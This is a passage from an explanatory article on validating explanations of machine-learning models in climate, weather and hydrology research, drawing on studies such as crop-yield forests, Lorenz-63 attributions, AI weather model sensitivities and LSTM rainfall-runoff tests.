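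Shuffling within a climate cluster swaps only similar values, which could lower a score even if the forest relied on the predictor as much as before. To test whether this explained the change, Sweet and colleagues scored the forests from the random scheme using values shuffled within clusters. The importances stayed close to the original ones, so the narrower shuffle does not explain the change. They suggest that early sunlight helped the forests fit patterns specific to the training data. Consistent with this, removing all three predictors for that month slightly lowered accuracy in cross-validation but slightly raised it on the held-out years and regions.

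Holding out years alone would not have exposed the problem. When the data were divided into blocks of consecutive years, the importance rankings had a rank correlation of 0.99 with those from random division, compared with 0.71 when the data were divided into climate clusters. Sweet and colleagues point out that climate varies relatively little from year to year, so a forest tested on new years in familiar places barely has to extrapolate. Scores also varied least between test parts under random division, so a researcher who took that variation as the uncertainty would have been most confident in the least plausible ranking.

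The evidence that the cluster ranking is closer to the truth is the researchers' knowledge of LPJmL. The model's simulated yields depend mainly on weather during the growing season, though earlier weather can affect soil water and soil temperature at sowing. This makes a high rank for sunlight before sowing implausible, but it doesn't show how much that sunlight actually affects yields. Rerunning LPJmL with different sunlight before sowing would measure the effect.

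The choice of held-out data determines which failures a test can find. *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (Sun, 2025) describes a weather model that could not accurately forecast Category 5 tropical cyclones after training without any Category 3–5 storms. Forecasts of strong storms in one region showed promise when the training data included strong storms from another. A test that held out only regions would have missed the failure on Category 5 storms.

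A model that relies on a proxy, such as greenness for soil moisture, can pass every test of this kind if the proxy tracks the driver everywhere. A model can also fail without having relied on a proxy, because a real driver can act differently in a new place. For example, rain has a weaker immediate effect on floods over permeable chalk, so a model that correctly identified rain as a driver in steep, rocky catchments could still fail there.

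### Simulating an outcome with a known driver

A semi-synthetic test asks whether a study's whole procedure could have found the right driver in its own data. Chen and colleagues did something similar when they simulated a drug response from real gene measurements. For a climate record, the steps are:

1. Keep the real predictors, with their correlations, trends and gaps.
2. Choose one predictor as the driver, calculate an artificial outcome from it, and add noise that is as large and as persistent as in the real outcome.
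3. Run the complete workflow on the artificial outcome, including any pruning of predictors, tuning, training and explanation.
4. Repeat with new noise and count how often the chosen driver ranks first. Then do the same with a different driver.

In the 40-year record with a correlation of 0.95, a regression ranks the wrong predictor first in about 16% of the repetitions, whether the driver is rain or greenness. If the regression ranks rain first in the real data, that result is about five times (84/16) as likely if rain is the driver as if greenness is. This is moderate evidence, and the calculation covers only those two possibilities. If a workflow ranked rain first 80% of the time whichever predictor was the driver, its ranking of the real data would not help to decide between them.

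The researcher can also withhold a driver in the simulation from the model, for example by calculating the outcome from soil moisture and then deleting the soil moisture column before training. The top-ranked predictor must then be a proxy, and the test shows how convincing that proxy would look in the workflow's results.

A workflow can pass a simulation test because the simulation is too easy. In the earlier example, errors in the rain gauges made greenness rank above measured rain even with unlimited data. Simulating the outcome from the recorded rain would not reveal this problem, because the recorded values would then be exactly the ones that act on the outcome. The researcher has to calculate the outcome first and then add gauge errors to the rain column. The result also depends on the formula used to calculate the outcome, since a workflow that recovers a straight-line effect may fail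 when rain matters only above a threshold.

Crop models such as LPJmL offer more realistic formulas. The study by Sweet and colleagues is close to a semi-synthetic test because it combines real climate data with calculated yields. But LPJmL's many drivers interact, so the study has no single correct ranking to check results against.

### Comparing explanations with known equations

When the governing equations are known, they supply a physical reference for an explanation. Higgs and colleagues derived theirs from the three equations of the Lorenz-63 system:

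$$\frac{dx}{dt}=10(y-x),\qquad \frac{dy}{dt}=x(28-z)-y,\qquad \frac{dz}{dt}=xy-\tfrac{8}{3}z.$$

The state moves around two lobes, like the wings of a butterfly, and sometimes crosses between them. Small differences grow quickly near the crossing and matter much less on the lobes. The researchers trained a network with three hidden layers on a long simulated path to predict the state 0.25 time units (25 simulation steps) ahead.

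To find the true sensitivities, they used the tangent-linear model, which follows a tiny change through the equations:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\begin{pmatrix}\delta x\\ \delta y\\ \delta z\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}-10&10&0\\ 28-z&-1&-x\\ y&x&-\tfrac83\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}\delta x\\ \delta y\\ \delta z\end{pmatrix}.$$

The reference for sensitivity is a set of nine numbers that measure how a change in each initial variable affects each forecast variable over the 25 steps. Putting the same physical sensitivities into the formulas for Input × Gradient and Integrated Gradients gives the two attribution references.

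Checking only the sign of attribution scores is a weak test. Excluding the version of layer-wise relevance propagation that favours positive signals, the attribution methods matched the sign of their own reference in 90–100% of cases, but they also matched the sign of the other attribution reference in 65–76%. The sizes of the scores distinguished the methods far more clearly. A researcher who checked only the sign could therefore accept an explanation for a different question.

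The network's explanations agreed least with the physics on the lobes, where its forecasts were best. Higgs and colleagues calculated how much more a small change grows in one direction than in another, a ratio that is high near the crossing. For six of the seven methods, explanation error, measured against each method's own reference, tended to fall as this ratio rose, with rank correlations of −0.46 to −0.80. Forecast error tended to rise with the ratio, with a correlation of 0.23.

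Training does little to correct errors in small sensitivities because they barely affect the predictions. Suppose the true sensitivities to two inputs are 0.1 and 0, and a network has swapped them. Its prediction error is only 0.1 times the difference between the inputs. If the true sensitivities were 5 and 0, the same swap would cause an error 50 times as large, and training would be much more likely to correct it.

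The tendency for good forecasts to come with poor explanations is less alarming than it sounds, because the measure of explanation error ignores the overall size of the sensitivities. Swapping sensitivities of 0.1 and 0 counts as much as swapping 5 and 0, although the first swap has little effect on the forecast. The correlation of 0.23 is also weak, so the two do not always occur together.

### Comparing AI weather models with physical ones

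Nobody has exact equations for the whole atmosphere at the scale of a forecast, but some physical weather models have an adjoint, a program that computes how sensitive one forecast quantity is to each initial condition. A neural network's gradient gives the same kind of sensitivity.

Baño-Medina, Sengupta and colleagues (2025), in *Are AI weather models learning atmospheric physics?*, compared the sensitivities of SFNO, a neural network that forecasts 73 atmospheric variables, with those of a physical model. They studied cyclone Xynthia, which struck western Europe in 2010, and asked which changes to the initial conditions would strengthen the wind over the Bay of Biscay 36 hours later. Both models were sensitive to a narrow band of moisture west of Portugal. Their sensitivity maps for moisture, temperature and north–south wind had very similar shapes, though the network's were smoother.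 The researchers then used the sensitivities to make small changes to the initial state. These changes strengthened the forecast winds, and reversing them weakened the winds. Moving the changes 20° west, away from the sensitive area, had almost no effect.

This is good evidence that the network had not simply picked up an unrelated pattern. However, the researchers call the comparison "purely qualitative" because the two models had different initial data, variables and grids. They also found a sensitivity high in the atmosphere and knew of no physical reason for it.

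SFNO also depended more on geopotential, which describes the height of pressure surfaces, than on any other variable. Baño-Medina and colleagues note that this partly masked the influence of the other variables. The likely reason is that geopotential is correlated with temperature, because air expands as it warms. Warming the layer between 1,000 and 500 hPa by 1°C raises its top by about 20 m, so a network can get information about the layer's temperature from geopotential. If so, a low sensitivity to temperature would not mean that temperature is unimportant to the storm.

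Tian, Holdaway and Kleist (2024), in *Exploring the Use of Machine Learning Weather Models in Data Assimilation*, found clearer faults in another network, GraphCast. They changed the wind at one point in a jet stream and followed the effect for six hours. In a physical model the disturbance moved downstream, but in GraphCast a strong signal also stayed at the original point. When they traced the temperature at one point back six hours, the physical model was sensitive to temperatures upstream, while GraphCast was sensitive only to the temperature at that same point. GraphCast was also about ten times as sensitive to humidity as the physical model. NeuralGCM, which combines physical equations with neural networks, showed upstream patterns, but with noise at several heights.

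The researchers had checked their derivative calculations to about 15 digits, so the odd patterns come from the networks, not the explanation method. Some of the humidity difference could still come from the physical reference, because its adjoint leaves out processes such as convection.

Collinear grid cells could explain part of the signal that did not move. In real weather, the wind at one point almost never changes without the wind nearby changing too, so the training data constrain the network's response to a broad change much better than its response to a change at a single point. Baño-Medina and colleagues' target was an average over a whole bay, which may have smoothed out errors in the single-point responses. The two studies also used different networks and forecast times, so they do not contradict each other.

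Testing a model on one storm or at one point does not validate it everywhere. *An AI-Based OSSE Framework to Evaluate Learned Physical Consistency* (2026) inserts observations into four AI weather models and checks whether the models' variables respond together as physics requires. How strongly they respond together differs between the tropics and higher latitudes, and with the surface and atmospheric conditions.

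### Changing one input at a time

Studies of river flow often test a model by changing its inputs and rerunning it. In *Spatial sensitivity of river flooding to changes in climate and land cover*, Slater, Coxon and Brunner (2024) modelled four decades of floods in 1,268 British catchments, then raised precipitation by 10%, air temperature by 1°C, or urban or forest cover by 10 percentage points. More rain and more urban land made the modelled floods larger, especially in catchments where groundwater supplies much of the flow. Warming and additional forest made them smaller, and the effect of warming was strongest in dry catchments with little groundwater.

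These directions are physically reasonable. Warmth dries the soil, for example, which leaves more room for rain to soak in. But the researchers state that the result for temperature assumes precipitation stays the same. Air can hold about 7% more water vapour for each degree of warming, so a warmer Britain could have heavier downpours as well as drier soil. The result describes only part of the effect of warming and is not a forecast of future floods.

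Land cover raises a similar problem, since new forest has to replace another type of cover. Planting trees on farmland would affect runoff differently from planting them on a former industrial site, even if both raised forest cover by 10 percentage points.

The table gives the change in prediction for each of the four near-equal models of rain and greenness when rain rises by one standard deviation, first with greenness fixed and then with greenness rising by its usual 0.95.

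| Model | Rain alone changes | Both change together |
|---|---|---|
| *f* = *P* | 1 | 1 |
| *f* = *V* | 0 | 0.95 |
| *f* = (*P* + *V*)/2 | 0.5 | 0.98 |
| *f* = 2*P* − *V* | 2 | 1.05 |

Changing rain and greenness together keeps the inputs plausible, and the models agree, but the result cannot separate the two effects. Changing rain alone separates them, but it moves the gap between rain and greenness by more than three times its standard deviation, so the training data provide little evidence about which answer is right. Raising rain by only 0.1 keeps the inputs realistic but does not solve this, because the models' predictions still change in the same proportions as before, by 0.1, 0, 0.05 and 0.2.

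Changing a single input can expose a response that makes no physical sense. Yokoo (2021), in *Capabilities of Deep Learning Models on Learning Physical Relationships*, ran an early test of this kind by giving a trained network hypothetical weather without precipitation. Bayati, Ameli and Razavi (2026), in *Interrogating the Functional Realism of Deep Learning Rainfall–Runoff Models*, use "functional realism" to mean how well a model's internal workings match defensible mechanisms of river flow. They studied a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a neural network that keeps a record of earlier inputs, in 672 North American catchments where it predicted well. They measured how a single pulse of precipitation, temperature or potential evapotranspiration affected the simulated flow over time.

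In more than 70% of the catchments fed mainly by rain, a brief rise in temperature increased the simulated flow even when no rain fell. In snowy catchments, the network often used potential evapotranspiration as a proxy for snowmelt. Both depend on warmth and sunlight, but evapotranspiration removes water from a catchment while snowmelt supplies it. Bayati and colleagues list seasonal confounding and training on a mixture of river types among the possible causes. The mixed training could explain the temperature result, because warmth does raise flow where there is snow to melt, and a network trained on both kinds of catchment might apply that relationship to rain-fed ones too.

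Kirchner (2026), in *Assessing behavior and performance of deep learning models using dynamic fingerprints*, proposes extracting the same response from the observations and comparing it with the model's, which helps to locate the fault. If warm spells also precede higher flow in the observed record, the network has reproduced a real association, and the mistake lies in reading it as a cause, which the match does not establish. If they do not, the network has learned something that is not in the data.

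The comparison is impossible for conditions that have never occurred. In *Unveiling the limits of deep learning models in hydrological extrapolation tasks*, Baste, Klotz and colleagues (2025) fed artificial storms of increasing intensity to an LSTM trained on 196 Swiss catchments. For storms beyond the record, they had to judge the LSTM's response against process knowledge and a hybrid model that includes conventional hydrological equations.

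### Understanding the model's parts

All these checks examine how a model's outputs respond to its inputs. In *Moving beyond post hoc explainable artificial intelligence*, O'Loughlin, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that this gives only statistical understanding, and that climate scientists should also seek component-level understanding, the ability to name the part of a model that causes a success or an error. Climate modellers do this when they trace a bias to the equations for clouds.

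One example is a network by Beucler and colleagues that imitates convection, with layers that force it to conserve energy and water. A network without those layers was more accurate in the climate it was trained on, but less accurate in a climate 4°C warmer. Its measured violation of the conservation laws rose from 458 to about 300,000 W² m⁻⁴, while the constrained network's violation stayed almost exactly zero. The researchers could explain this difference because they had designed the layers to enforce those laws.

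Such a layer rules out predictions that break a conservation law, but many wrong explanations are consistent with such laws. In the water-release example, a model could balance the water budget and still attribute water that evaporated from the soil to plants. A third network, which was only penalised for violations during training, also did better than the unconstrained network in the warmer climate, so the gain in accuracy did not require a special component. O'Loughlin and colleagues also acknowledge that the parts of a climate model interact, so its behaviour is not just the sum of what each part does.

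Explaining finished models is useful in practice because researchers often cannot redesign them. Higgs and colleagues note that methods applied after training can test newly published models quickly and in a consistent way. Tian and colleagues used such methods to find faults in GraphCast, a model they had not built.

SFNO, the network in the Xynthia study, shows how the two approaches complement each other. O'Loughlin and colleagues describe how its developers traced instability in an earlier version to a mathematical transform suited to a flat grid. When they replaced it with one suited to a sphere, forecasts stayed stable for up to a year, rather than less than ten days. The role of the transform explains the stability, but Baño-Medina and colleagues still had to analyse the finished network to discover how heavily it relied on geopotential.
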